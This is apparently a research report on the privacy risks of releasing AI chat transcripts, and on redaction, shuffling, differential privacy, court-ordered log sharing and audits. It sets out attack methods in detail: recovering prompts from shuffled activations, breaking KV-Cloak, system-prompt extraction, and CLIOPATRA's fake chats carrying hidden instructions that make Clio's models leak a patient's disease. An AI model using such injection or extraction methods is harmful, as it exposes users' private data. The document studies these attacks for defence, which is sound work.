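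Synthetic transcripts are also less useful. The mix of topics in the synthetic WildChat data scored 0.63 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than an even spread across topics. GPT-4o rated the synthetic conversations 3.3 out of 5 for coherence and the real ones 4.1. A newer model would probably write better text, but an overseer still couldn't use synthetic transcripts to investigate a real incident. If the overseer only wants to know which topics are common, aggregate summaries may be enough.

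### Ranking the treatments

AURA with its full list ranks first because it protected users best against agents with web search, the strongest attackers in these studies. It has not been tested against someone who already knows the user, like the attacker with three facts. Synthetic replacement did well against that attacker on chat data but has not been tested against web-search agents, so its second place is provisional. Web-search agents identified too many people under the other treatments, so those are ranked by how badly they failed. Masking comes last, as it did in AgentDoxx.

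| Rank | Treatment | Result against the strongest attack tested | Did the attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeated rewriting, guided by a web-search attack | Agents identified 0 to 7 of 53 people | No |
| 2 | Synthetic replacement, not tied to individual records | An attacker with three facts learned nothing more on average | No |
| 3 | Repeated rewriting with a fixed list of categories | Agents identified 3 to 14 of 53 | No |
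| 4 | One free rewrite by a model | Agents identified 11 to 18 of 53 | No |
| 5 | Generalising details with small edits | Agents identified 23 to 33 of 53 | No |
| 6 | Masking names and numbers | Agents identified 26 to 40 of 53 | Only in the tests that filled in the blanks |

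## Shuffling, adding noise and differential privacy

Redaction depends on someone noticing which details are risky. A company can instead shuffle the whole release or add random noise to it, without judging each detail. Differential privacy is the strictest version of this approach because it sets a numerical limit on how much anyone can learn from one person's data.

"Shuffling" can mean four quite different operations, and each hinders a different attack.

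| What the company shuffles | Attack it hinders | What an attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Words or sentences in a response | Recovering exact wording, especially with an inverter trained on normal text | Topic, vocabulary, names and length |
| Turns in a conversation | Following how the conversation developed | Everything inside each turn |
| Records of different users, after removing the links between them | Combining several responses from one person | Whatever a single record reveals |
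| Numbers in a model's activations | Trying every possible order | The whole prompt, for someone with the model's weights |

### Reordering words and turns

Suppose a response reads "Try lentil soup tonight with no added salt." Shuffling the words might produce "salt soup no tonight added Try with lentil". A reader can still see that it concerns low-salt food. Reordering whole sentences hides even less, because each sentence remains readable.

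Readers can often restore the order too. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) trained a model on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, each scrambled in six ways. Such a model can restore "Sam throws the rock" because a rock can't throw Sam. But "Sam beats John" could just as well have been "John beats Sam", so shuffling can hide who did what to whom.

Long sentences are harder to restore after shuffling than short ones. *Language Re-generation* (Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues, 2026) trained small GPT-2 models to undo a full shuffle. The models restored about 23% of short spoken sentences exactly, but almost none of the sentences from books, which averaged 47 words. For these, they often wrote fluent text that didn't match the original. The models were deliberately weak attackers, because they had previously been trained only on scrambled English. A current model would probably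 do better.

*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng et al., 2026) tested whether a small language model could restore the token order of 602 real chat prompts. The model was given the correct tokens in groups of 16, with the order inside each group unknown. It put 29% of tokens in the right position and restored only one prompt exactly. The reordered prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.947 to the originals, but the similarity was already 0.817 with the tokens in random order.

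An attacker may not need the order of the tokens. In another test, Yi and colleagues hid a password, card number or other sensitive value in each of 100 synthetic requests. The attacker knew the surrounding text and had a list of 100 possible values. Using only the unordered tokens, the attack ranked the right value first in 95 cases and tied it with one other value in the remaining five. Even without a list, an attacker who has the shuffled digits of a four-digit PIN has at most 24 possibilities to try, rather than 10,000.

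Shuffling words also doesn't change the length of a response, and in Fairoze and colleagues' WildChat experiment, length alone was often enough to infer the secret digit.

Nobody appears to have measured how much reordering turns protects users. It probably does little, since a question and its answer usually share enough words for a model to match them. It would also make oversight much harder, because an auditor couldn't tell whether an agent made a payment before or after the user approved it. Shuffling words is even worse for oversight, since an auditor couldn't tell "take half, not the full dose" from "take the full dose, not half".

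### Breaking the link between one user's records

To unlink records, a company removes account numbers, gives each conversation its own random label, and shuffles the file. Unlinking is the most useful kind of shuffling because many attacks depend on combining weak clues. In the blood-pressure example, two low-sodium suggestions could raise the attacker's estimate from 5% to 88%. If the attacker can't tell that both went to the same person, the estimate for each record reaches only 39%.

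Unlinking also helps against re-identification. Ko and colleagues report that their agent named one person from masked ChatGPT logs by combining an affiliation, a topic, a rough location, a professional role and the timing of some activities, none of which was enough by itself. But the logs already had no user labels, so removing labels doesn't protect someone whose clues all appear in one conversation, or whose conversations an agent can link.

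Leftover metadata can let someone link a user's conversations again after they have been separated. WildChat distinguishes users by hashed IP addresses, which are scrambled but stay the same from one conversation to the next. Pham and colleagues combined these with two pieces of browser information to decide which conversations came from the same user. A company should remove such fields and make timestamps less precise.

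Writing style could also link a user's conversations. *PromptPrint* (2026) studies prompting habits as a kind of fingerprint, using only the first message of each conversation because users may pick up the model's vocabulary later. Releasing only the responses removes most of this evidence, but a user who keeps returning to the same unusual topic may still be easy to track across conversations.

Unlinking users does not protect a system prompt, because all of a product's conversations usually share it. If the company has several responses to the same user message, it should publish only one, since extra responses make the wording easier to recover.

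If published records don't show which conversations came from the same user, an overseer can't see patterns that develop over several conversations. For example, someone might split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests on different days. A company could publish unlinked records and let an auditor see the links.

### Permuting a model's activations

Some systems shuffle a model's activations before another party sees them. The usual justification is that there are so many possible orders. *PermLLM* (2024), a system for running a model without revealing the user's input, reports more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orders for one of its steps, which is too many for any computer to try.

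*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker who has the model's weights can recover a prompt from shuffled hidden states, one token at a time. The method is similar to SIPIT, which works on states in their normal order, but here the attacker compares each candidate token with all the shuffled states and sets the matching state aside. Each state depends on its own token and every token before it, so the matches also reveal the order.

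If the system has also shuffled the numbers inside each state, the attacker sorts both lists of numbers before comparing them. Sorting puts the numbers in the same order however they were shuffled, so the shuffle no longer matters.

Guessing a 50-token prompt one token at a time takes at most 1.6 million attempts with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while 50 hidden states have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders. Thomas and colleagues used a language model to suggest likely tokens first, which reduced the work to about 100 attempts per token and typically two minutes per prompt. When both kinds of shuffling were applied at once, they recovered at least 99.0% of prompts perfectly from Gemma 2 2B and at least 97.6% from Llama 3.1 8B, at every layer tested. *Hidden No More*, the conference version of this work, reports that the attack remains effective against several defences based on noise.

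Yi and colleagues broke a more elaborate defence, KV-Cloak. It is meant to protect the key-value cache, where a model stores numbers about earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. KV-Cloak applies secret transformations to each block of 16 tokens and puts the rows in a fresh random order, one of about 21 trillion. It also adds a marker to one row so that the system can undo the shuffle.

The attacker sends a prompt that repeats one token many times. Every row of a block is then identical, so reordering the rows changes only the position of the marker. The block has only 16 possible versions instead of 21 trillion. The differences between those 16 reveal the secret transformations, which KV-Cloak reuses for other people's prompts.

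A probe of 2,048 tokens was enough in all 100 trials. On all eleven models tested, the attack then recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 WildChat prompts, but not the order of tokens within each block. Changing the secrets reduced recovery to 0.4% until the attacker sent a new probe.

This attack requires the attacker's own cache as well as the victim's. A former user of the service might find both in a published file. Yi and colleagues recommend encrypting caches, which protects them in storage but doesn't help if the company wants the public to read them. The safest choice is to leave activations out of a public release.

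### Attacks that haven't adapted to the noise

In their work on prompt inversion, Ye and colleagues altered GPT-2's responses to 2,000 prompts by replacing some words with synonyms, swapping words at random, or substituting random dictionary words. They then measured how well GPT-2 could recover the prompts from the altered responses. They report that its uncertainty, its confidence in the true prompt and the BLEU score of its guesses all "drift sharply" under these changes.

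This is weak evidence for a defence. GPT-2 had no training in prompt inversion, and its BLEU score was only 4.75 even on the unaltered text. The experiment shows that a model trained on normal text performs worse on unfamiliar text. Inv²A, the trained attack, still outperformed output2prompt when Ye and colleagues replaced words in the responses with synonyms, but that comparison doesn't show how much either attack could still recover.

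Ye and colleagues don't report retraining Inv²A on altered responses. A serious attacker would make the same changes to a set of practice responses and train a new inverter on them. That inverter could learn that "broth" often stands for "soup", or that word order no longer means much. It couldn't recover a drug name that the company had replaced with an unrelated random word, unless the rest of the response revealed it. A company should therefore test any kind of noise against both an ordinary attack and one trained on the noisy text.

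### Changing how the model writes

A company can also reduce leakage while the model is writing, although this only protects future transcripts. One option is to change how much the responses vary. Near-identical responses leak little, as the number lists and repeated jokes showed, but lowering the temperature doesn't always make responses to different prompts more alike.

Suppose the low-sodium suggestion from earlier is a single choice, which the model makes with probability 0.6 for users with high blood pressure and 0.05 for everyone else. At temperature 2, these probabilities become 0.55 and 0.19, and a suggestion raises the attacker's estimate that the user has the condition from 5% to only 13%. At temperature 0.5, they become 0.69 and 0.003, and the estimate rises to 93%. At temperature 0, the model makes the suggestion to every user with the condition and to nobody else. If the original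 probability for users with the condition had been 0.4 instead of 0.6, the model would never make the suggestion at temperature 0, so the choice would reveal nothing.

In Ye and colleagues' tests, temperature made only a modest difference to prompt inversion. Inv²A's BLEU score was 35.4 at temperature 0.5, 34.8 at temperature 1 and 30.1 at temperature 2. Its exact recovery rates at the same temperatures were 6.9%, 7.0% and 4.6%. They had trained the attack on responses generated at temperature 1.5, so training it on responses generated at temperature 2 might restore some of the lost performance.

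They found that adding random noise to the model's first layer worked better than raising the temperature. But a setting they considered a reasonable balance still lowered the BLEU score of the model's own responses by about 8%. Adding noise to the token probabilities might also work, but Bhardwaj and colleagues' pilot with number tokens was too small to tell.

*DP-Fusion* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee by provably limiting how much tokens marked as sensitive can influence each token the model writes. Someone still has to decide what is private and mark those tokens.

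*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) instead checks each response for system prompt leaks before sending it. It calculates the average log-probability of the response's tokens, given the system prompt, and compares it with typical values for responses written with and without that prompt. If the response looks too much like one written with the prompt, the model writes a new response using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions.

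Refusing to respond would be simpler but would also leak information. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an email assistant with a secret limit of 100 words. An attacker tells it to repeat "I draft at most 50 words", then tries other numbers. If the service blocks responses that reveal the prompt, it refuses when the guess is close to 100. With the dummy prompt, the model repeats every guess.

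The table shows how well two attacks worked on 79 real system prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots. The last column gives an attack's score when the model has no system prompt to leak.

| Model and attack | Score used | No defence | PromptKeeper | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked for its prompt | BLEU | 31.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B, asked for its prompt | BLEU | 30.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
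| Llama 3.1 8B, output2prompt | Token F1 | 33.6 | 24.5 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B, output2prompt | Token F1 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 21.5 |

PromptKeeper almost completely prevented direct requests from revealing the prompt. For a published file, output2prompt is the more relevant attack, because it needs only ordinary responses. Against output2prompt, PromptKeeper removed about 78% of the attack's gain over the last column for Llama and 60% for Mistral.

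A large release would give an attacker more leaking responses to use. At the setting used here, PromptKeeper's test should miss about 5% of responses that leak. If 100,000 responses each leaked a little, about 5,000 would pass, compared with the 64 that output2prompt needed in its original tests. The responses that pass should be the ones least affected by the prompt, so each would reveal less. PromptKeeper also needs the model's log-probabilities, and it protects only the system prompt, not what users type.

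### What differential privacy guarantees

Of the defences described so far, only DP-Fusion puts a provable limit on what a future attacker could learn, and it does so with a form of differential privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies attacks on summaries of chatbot use, gives the standard definition of differential privacy. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

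Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M(D) is what the company publishes. The number ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. If δ is zero, changing that record can multiply the probability by at most e^ε.

That limits how far an attacker can update a belief about the record. If the attacker starts with probability p that a user has high blood pressure, and already knows everyone else's records, the highest estimate the release allows is

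p × e^ε / (p × e^ε + 1 − p)

With a prior of 5% and ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, and the estimate stays between 1.9% and 12.5%. With ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, and the estimate can reach 89%. Both releases are "differentially private", so the term means little without the value of ε.

In the low-sodium example, a small privacy budget would make the suggestion less specific to users with high blood pressure. The model was 12 times as likely to make the suggestion to these users as to others, which requires an ε of about 2.5. To meet ε = 1 while still making the suggestion to 60% of users with the condition, the model would have to make it to at least 22% of everyone else.

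The δ term allows the limit to fail with a small probability, so δ has to be tiny. A method that publishes each record in full with probability 0.001, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. It would expose about 1,000 records in a file of a million.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide general facts. If a release shows that most night-shift workers who use a service ask about blood pressure, a reader can apply that to any night-shift worker, including one whose record isn't in the file.

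### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers one record, which in text could be a word, a sentence, a response, a conversation or everything from one user. The choice of record matters as much as ε, because budgets add up. If a company protects each response with ε = 1 and publishes five responses from the same user, the total budget for that user can reach 5, and the limit on the attacker's estimate rises from 12.5% to 89%. Unlinking the responses may make them harder to combine, but it doesn't improve this guarantee.

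Word-level budgets add up even faster. At ε = 1 per word, a 100-word response could use a total budget of 100, which puts no meaningful limit on what an attacker could learn about the whole response.

*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) warns that ε values aren't comparable between rewriting systems, because some protect tokens and others protect sentences. It proposes a practical test in which an attacker sees a rewritten text and tries to pick the original from a set of candidates. A company could use the same test to compare two systems on its own transcripts.

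A company releasing transcripts should usually treat everything from one user as a single record, because an attacker would combine that user's conversations. If this is impractical, the company could limit how many conversations each user contributes.

### What private rewriting costs

Most private rewriting systems process each text separately. For a small ε to cover a whole response, any two responses must have similar chances of producing the same rewritten text. Readers could then barely tell whether a rewritten text came from a soup recipe or from advice on halving a dose, so the release would be useless. Researchers therefore protect units smaller than a whole response or use a very large ε.

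*With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) tested three systems on online reviews. The table gives some of its results for DP-BART, which rewrites whole texts. "Usefulness" is how well a model can still do an ordinary task with the reviews. The attack columns score two attackers' attempts to infer something private about the reviewers. One attacker was trained on the original reviews, and the other was retrained on rewritten reviews.

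| Reviews and budget | Usefulness | Attacker trained on originals | Attacker retrained on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, no rewriting | 99.3 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Trustpilot, ε = 500 | 94.0 | 59.1 | 59.5 |
| Trustpilot, ε = 1,500 | 98.6 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Yelp, no rewriting | 97.4 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Yelp, ε = 500 | 82.1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Yelp, ε = 1,500 | 91.6 | 6.8 | 7.7 |

A privacy budget of 500 would allow an attacker's confidence to rise from 5% to near certainty, so the formal guarantee offers no meaningful protection here. The lower attack scores are ordinary test results, like those for redaction, and a better attack could raise them. Retraining the attacker improved its scores on Trustpilot but gave mixed results on Yelp. At ε = 1,500 on Yelp, retraining reversed most of the drop in the attacker's score, so a company that tested only the original attacker would have overestimated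 the protection.

*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) examines another attack on such text, in which a language model uses the context to reconstruct what word-level privacy methods have replaced. A valid privacy guarantee still holds against this attack, but it protects each word, not the meaning of the passage.

Private rewriting can also lose much of the original message. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) compared rewrites with reference versions, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. DP-Prompt, which has a language model paraphrase the text, scored 0.17. DP-MLM, which replaces words one at a time, scored 0.49, and a single rewrite by GPT-4 with no formal privacy guarantee scored 0.57.

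Rewriting only the risky passages keeps the text more useful than rewriting all of it. *DP-IPI* (2026) applied private rewriting to hospital admission notes and tested how useful they remained to models for four medical prediction tasks. Rewriting the full notes made them less useful, especially with small privacy budgets. When *DP-IPI* rewrote only the indirect identifiers it had detected, the notes stayed about as useful as the originals. But the privacy guarantee then covers only the rewritten passages, so a phrase the detector misses, such as "the only vet on Skerra", stays in the file.

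Differential privacy works much better for summaries of many conversations, because one person's record makes little difference to a large total. *Urania* (2025) has a language model extract keywords from chatbot conversations, then groups and counts them with differentially private methods. Its guarantee covers the whole process and doesn't depend on the model following instructions to leave out private details.

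Google has used Urania to analyze conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes the analysis, in which the researchers couldn't look at individual images or conversations. It also cites earlier evaluations of Urania, in which an attack that tried to detect whether a given conversation was in the data revealed little leakage, and evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones.

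An overseer could use such a summary to see whether many people ask about changing the dose of their medicine, but would still need access to Marta's transcript to find out whether the model told her to halve her dose.

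## Choosing between publishing, sharing and auditing in place

Once a company publishes transcripts, anyone can try to infer the prompts from the responses for as long as copies exist. The company can reduce that risk without editing the transcripts if it limits who reads them. It can share them with named people under restrictions, let auditors read them on its own systems, or release only summaries. It can also show approved readers the prompts, which overseers often need.

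### What overseers lose without the prompts

The same response can be proper or harmful depending on what the user asked. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, describes a user who asks a chatbot for an email requesting an overdue payment. The user might be running a phishing scam, or might just find it awkward to ask an associate for money.

The prompt would reveal the user's purpose in some of these cases, such as when the user asked for an email that looks as if it came from a bank. But a careful scammer would ask for an ordinary payment reminder. Nicholas uses the example to show that even complete chat logs don't reveal what the user did with the text.

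In the earlier example, the model told Marta to halve her dose if it made her dizzy. A reviewer who sees only the response can't tell whether the model was repeating her doctor's instruction from the prompt or giving unsafe advice of its own. The reviewer also needs the prompt to judge a refusal, because "I can't help with that" is a good response to a request for a bomb recipe but a bad one to a question about a bee sting.

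A company that can't release prompts could attach a short label to each response, such as "user quoted a doctor" or "user pasted this text". Reviewers would then have to trust whoever wrote the labels, so an auditor with access to the prompts should check a random sample. The labels also need testing for leaks, since "user quoted a doctor" is a fact about the user.

### A lab's own agents and private users

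The case for publishing is much stronger for transcripts of an AI lab's own agents than for those of private users. Employees or other AI systems write the agents' prompts for work, and most of the secrets in them, such as code, training methods and unpatched security flaws, belong to the company. The public has a strong interest in how these agents behave, because the agents help build later models. Many private users would never have typed their prompts if they had expected strangers to read them.

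The two kinds of transcript can overlap. If a lab's agent investigates a complaint about bad medical advice, the agent's prompt may contain the user's whole conversation. A company should therefore classify each transcript by the data in it, regardless of who ran the agent.

### Publishing: total research transparency

The most ambitious proposal for publishing comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Its Plan A, part of a later scenario called AI 2040, would have the United States and China regulate advanced AI development together. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by an evaluator at the AI testing organisation METR, quotes the central idea: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Any member of the public could also see roughly what an AI researcher can see and run roughly the same experiments.

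The plan separates the data centres that develop models from those that serve customers. In the research centres, one database would hold model weights, activations, and some training data and settings, and no person could look inside it. A second database would hold the rest, including code, prompts and the models' reasoning. Anyone could request material from the second database, and everything that left the building would also go into a public archive.

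To further protect the weights, the plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to transfer out. The cap hardly restricts text, since a megabyte holds about 250 pages.

Consumer use would be far more private. Most of it would run in the other data centres, where companies could choose to keep no logs, but only for models somewhat behind the most advanced ones. Companies would have to log risky work, such as building robots or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry those logs between sites to safety researchers.

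The plan's backers want outsiders to be able to check a company's safety claims. Most of the people with the best evidence work for the companies, which gives them a conflict of interest. The backers also expect companies to race less if none of them can keep a new method secret.

They concede that researchers might avoid tests that could embarrass their employer if they couldn't hide the results. They guess that roughly 67% of progress in algorithms would leak, or roughly 47% if auditors filtered what left the research centres. The METR evaluator supports the idea but calls it "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

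A company could adopt a small part of this plan now by publishing transcripts of its research agents working on invented tasks. It would still need to search the transcripts for passwords, security flaws and customer data. The plan doesn't justify publishing private users' chats, which it is meant to keep out of the public archive.

### Sharing under restrictions: 20 million ChatGPT logs

The largest test of restricted sharing comes from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers later joined. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, so they asked for "user queries paired with responses to those queries". The queries matter because a user may have pasted in an article for proofreading, and a passage copied from the query isn't evidence of what the model learned in training.

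The publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. The two sides then disputed whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant part. On 10 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details.

The table compares the objection OpenAI (2025) filed that month with a letter from the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) and gives the judges' answers.

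| Question | OpenAI | The publishers | The judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the publishers need every conversation? | No. By their own estimate, at most 0.006% could be relevant, and search terms would find those | Yes. Many users ask about current events, products and recipes, which the publishers cover | Yes. Conversations with no copied text may still matter to OpenAI's fair-use defence |
| Does removing identifiers protect users enough? | No. Reporters identified a woman from anonymised AOL searches in 2006 | Yes, together with a court order that limits who can read the logs | OpenAI had not explained why these protections were inadequate |
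| How strong is the users' claim to privacy? | Strong. An appeals court protected irrelevant wiretapped calls in a 2010 case | OpenAI's privacy concern is a "pretext" | Weaker than in the wiretap case, because users gave their chats to OpenAI voluntarily |

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found Judge Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that the access rules let the publishers' team search the logs but not copy or print anything that isn't directly relevant.

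OpenAI was right that removing identifiers leaves many people identifiable, as the tests on masked interviews showed. The publishers' better argument is the court order, which makes misuse punishable and keeps the logs away from most potential attackers. Neither filing includes a measured re-identification rate, although OpenAI could have tested a few thousand conversations. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the sample would contain 20,000 identifiable conversations.

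Search terms would have exposed far fewer people. The publishers' estimate of 0.001% to 0.006% comes to 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI cited a 2021 case in which a judge ordered such a search of chats with an automated weight-loss coach. But a search has to catch paraphrases as well as exact copies, and the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to run it. The publishers also objected that negotiating the terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy.

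The number of readers also grew. OpenAI (2025) noted in its updated objection that the order now extended to the class plaintiffs in the combined litigation.

### When redaction removes the evidence

OpenAI delivered the logs on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work with fewer redactions (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*).

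OpenAI produced a new version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In a later motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) complain that this version still masked some of their own names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles. A standard masking tool would do the same, because it masks the names of organisations, including newspapers. A company should ask reviewers which names they need to see before it masks anything.

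The publishers also allege that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected, partly because it had deleted the originals. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT retrieved news from the web. This is the publishers' account, but the dispute would be easier to settle if an independent party had drawn and stored the sample.

Preserving evidence also reduces privacy. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even though some users had asked for them to be deleted. The publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting logs anyway.

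Courts can also order companies to produce extra copies. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These appear to be two collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, that the News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had already de-identified for its own tests.

In July, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to penalise it for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

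Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, on 4 September. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million logs, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI repeated the figure in a 23 October brief, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The court had not ruled when Rijo (2026) reviewed the case on 2 November in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

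### Clean rooms and donated chats

Lawsuits are a poor way to arrange routine research. In 2024, when AI companies gave researchers no access to data on how people used their products, Nicholas proposed three ways to provide it in a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group. Companies could publish statistics about risky uses such as health advice, give researchers direct access with technical protections, or let users donate their own chats.

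Donation raises few privacy concerns because users choose to take part, but the volunteers may not be typical users. Nicholas suggested differential privacy and data clean rooms for direct access. A clean room is a controlled system where researchers can analyze data but take away only approved results. Nicholas warned that such protections might not reduce the risk enough to justify direct access.

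Even approved results can reveal what one person asked when they are combined. Suppose a clean room releases a count of 412 people in a district who asked about blood-pressure medicine, and then a count of 411 who asked and aren't vets. Both groups are large, but if the district has only one vet, the difference between the counts shows that the vet asked. Differential privacy prevents this by adding enough random noise to hide a difference of one. Without it, the clean room's operators have to check each new result against all the earlier ones.

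### Auditing in place

In an audit, outside evaluators examine a company's internal information and publish their findings, usually after the company has removed some details. Very few people see private users' transcripts this way. If the company allows it, the evaluators can also read prompts and responses together.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, on the danger of companies losing control of their AI systems, shows how limited such access can be. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in it. According to the post on Planned Obsolescence, METR had to send written questions that were obviously connected to the risk, and could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose.

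For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. When the redactions were complete and the group could talk to more people, new considerations immediately came up. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without having the blueprints.

METR has also placed a tester inside a company. For three weeks, the tester couldn't tell even their own manager how the work was going. METR wants more of these embedded assessments and thinks audits are the most likely alternative to full transparency.

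The AI Futures Project describes a stronger version, which it calls filtered transparency. American and Chinese auditors would work inside the research centres with enough access to judge safety. They would then publish reports with redactions that both countries approved.

The public can't check an auditor's conclusions against the transcripts, so the terms of the audit matter. The auditor should draw the sample, because a company that picks the transcripts can leave out the worst ones. The report should state how much the company redacted and for what kinds of reasons. Quotations need the same leak tests as a public release, because one memorable sentence may be enough to identify the user who wrote it.

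### Aggregate summaries: how Clio works

Some companies publish only summaries of what many people asked. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, now has the name Anthropic Insights. According to *CLIOPATRA*, a study of attacks on such systems first released in March 2026, Clio works in four main steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of one aspect of it, such as the user's request. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
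2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Clio then groups similar descriptions and drops any group with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
3. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group, along with some from other groups for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio accepts a grade of 3 or higher.

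Each step can catch something an earlier one missed. But the first, third and fourth steps depend on a model following its instructions, and the minimum group size depends on the other conversations in a group being genuine.

### How CLIOPATRA attacks it

*CLIOPATRA* breaks that assumption. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn which disease they mentioned in a chat. The attacker sends the service many fake chats with the same age, gender and symptom, so that Clio will group them with the real one. The fake chats also contain hidden instructions for Clio's models to keep the medical details and include them in the summary.

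If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker sends 49 fake chats, which are too few on their own for Clio to publish a summary. If the target's chat is grouped with them, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes a summary that covers only one real patient.

The researchers ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 real WildChat conversations. They repeated the test for 100 synthetic patients, adding one patient's chat each time. Without the summaries, an attacker choosing from a known list of diseases guessed the right one 22% of the time. The table shows how often the attacker was right when it had the summaries and knew one symptom.

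| Models running Clio | Target grouped with the fake chats | Right disease, by keyword search | Right disease, with a language model reading the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama | 52% | 37% | 42% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% |

These rates include guesses the attacker made when the summaries revealed nothing useful. A more cautious attacker answered only when a summary named a disease. With Qwen, it answered for 65% of the patients, the source of the paper's headline figure, and was almost always right. With Claude, which Anthropic itself uses, it answered for only 17% but was right every time, so those 17 patients had no protection, regardless of the average.

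The attack weakens as the number of conversations grows. With Claude, an attacker who knew five symptoms extracted the disease of 26% of patients among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Clio normally runs on far larger sets, where the rate may be lower still. But an attacker can choose a target and try again with each new set of summaries, so even a 2% success rate is high.

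A stealthier version disguised the result as a request for a paper about Covid-19 and the disease. At most 15% of the summaries mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms, so a human checker would see little wrong with most of them. The main tests left out Clio's final privacy grading, but the researchers report separately that such grading misses major leaks.

The researchers told Anthropic about the attack before publishing. Anthropic questioned how feasible it was in practice but acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content in the descriptions and summaries, and tighter limits on who could use Clio.

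In August 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with the system. The Imperial College team tested the pilot's published data and identified nobody. *CLIOPATRA* replies that the test didn't consider someone who plants conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances would know when and what to plant.

Requiring a minimum number of separate users per group would make the attack harder, because the attacker would need more accounts. Differential privacy, which Urania uses, gives stronger protection, because its guarantee holds whatever the other records contain, including fake ones.

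### One decision worked through

Suppose a company wants to publish 10,000 responses in which its assistant discusses medicines, so that outside researchers can look for unsafe advice. Each response comes from a different user. (The test results below are invented.)

The company keeps the response, the model version and the month. It removes the log-probabilities, activations, token times, reasoning, tool calls and account labels. Because all 10,000 conversations share one system prompt, the company assumes readers will be able to reconstruct much of it. The company therefore changes an access code in the prompt.

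Anyone could download the file, including insurers, employers and relatives. A relative may already know the user's job, town and one symptom, which makes the user much easier to identify.

**Tests.** The company sets its limits before running the four tests.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker reconstruct the prompt? | The attacker recovers 22% of the private details in the prompts, compared with 6% without the responses | Fails a limit of 5 points above the baseline |
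| Do responses give away facts about the user? | A flag for diabetes is right 70% of the time | Fails a limit of 20% |
| Do they carry hidden traces of a secret? | Decoders do no better than ones trained on shuffled secrets | Passes |
| Can an attacker name the user? | An agent with web search identifies nobody in 500 attempts | Uncertain |

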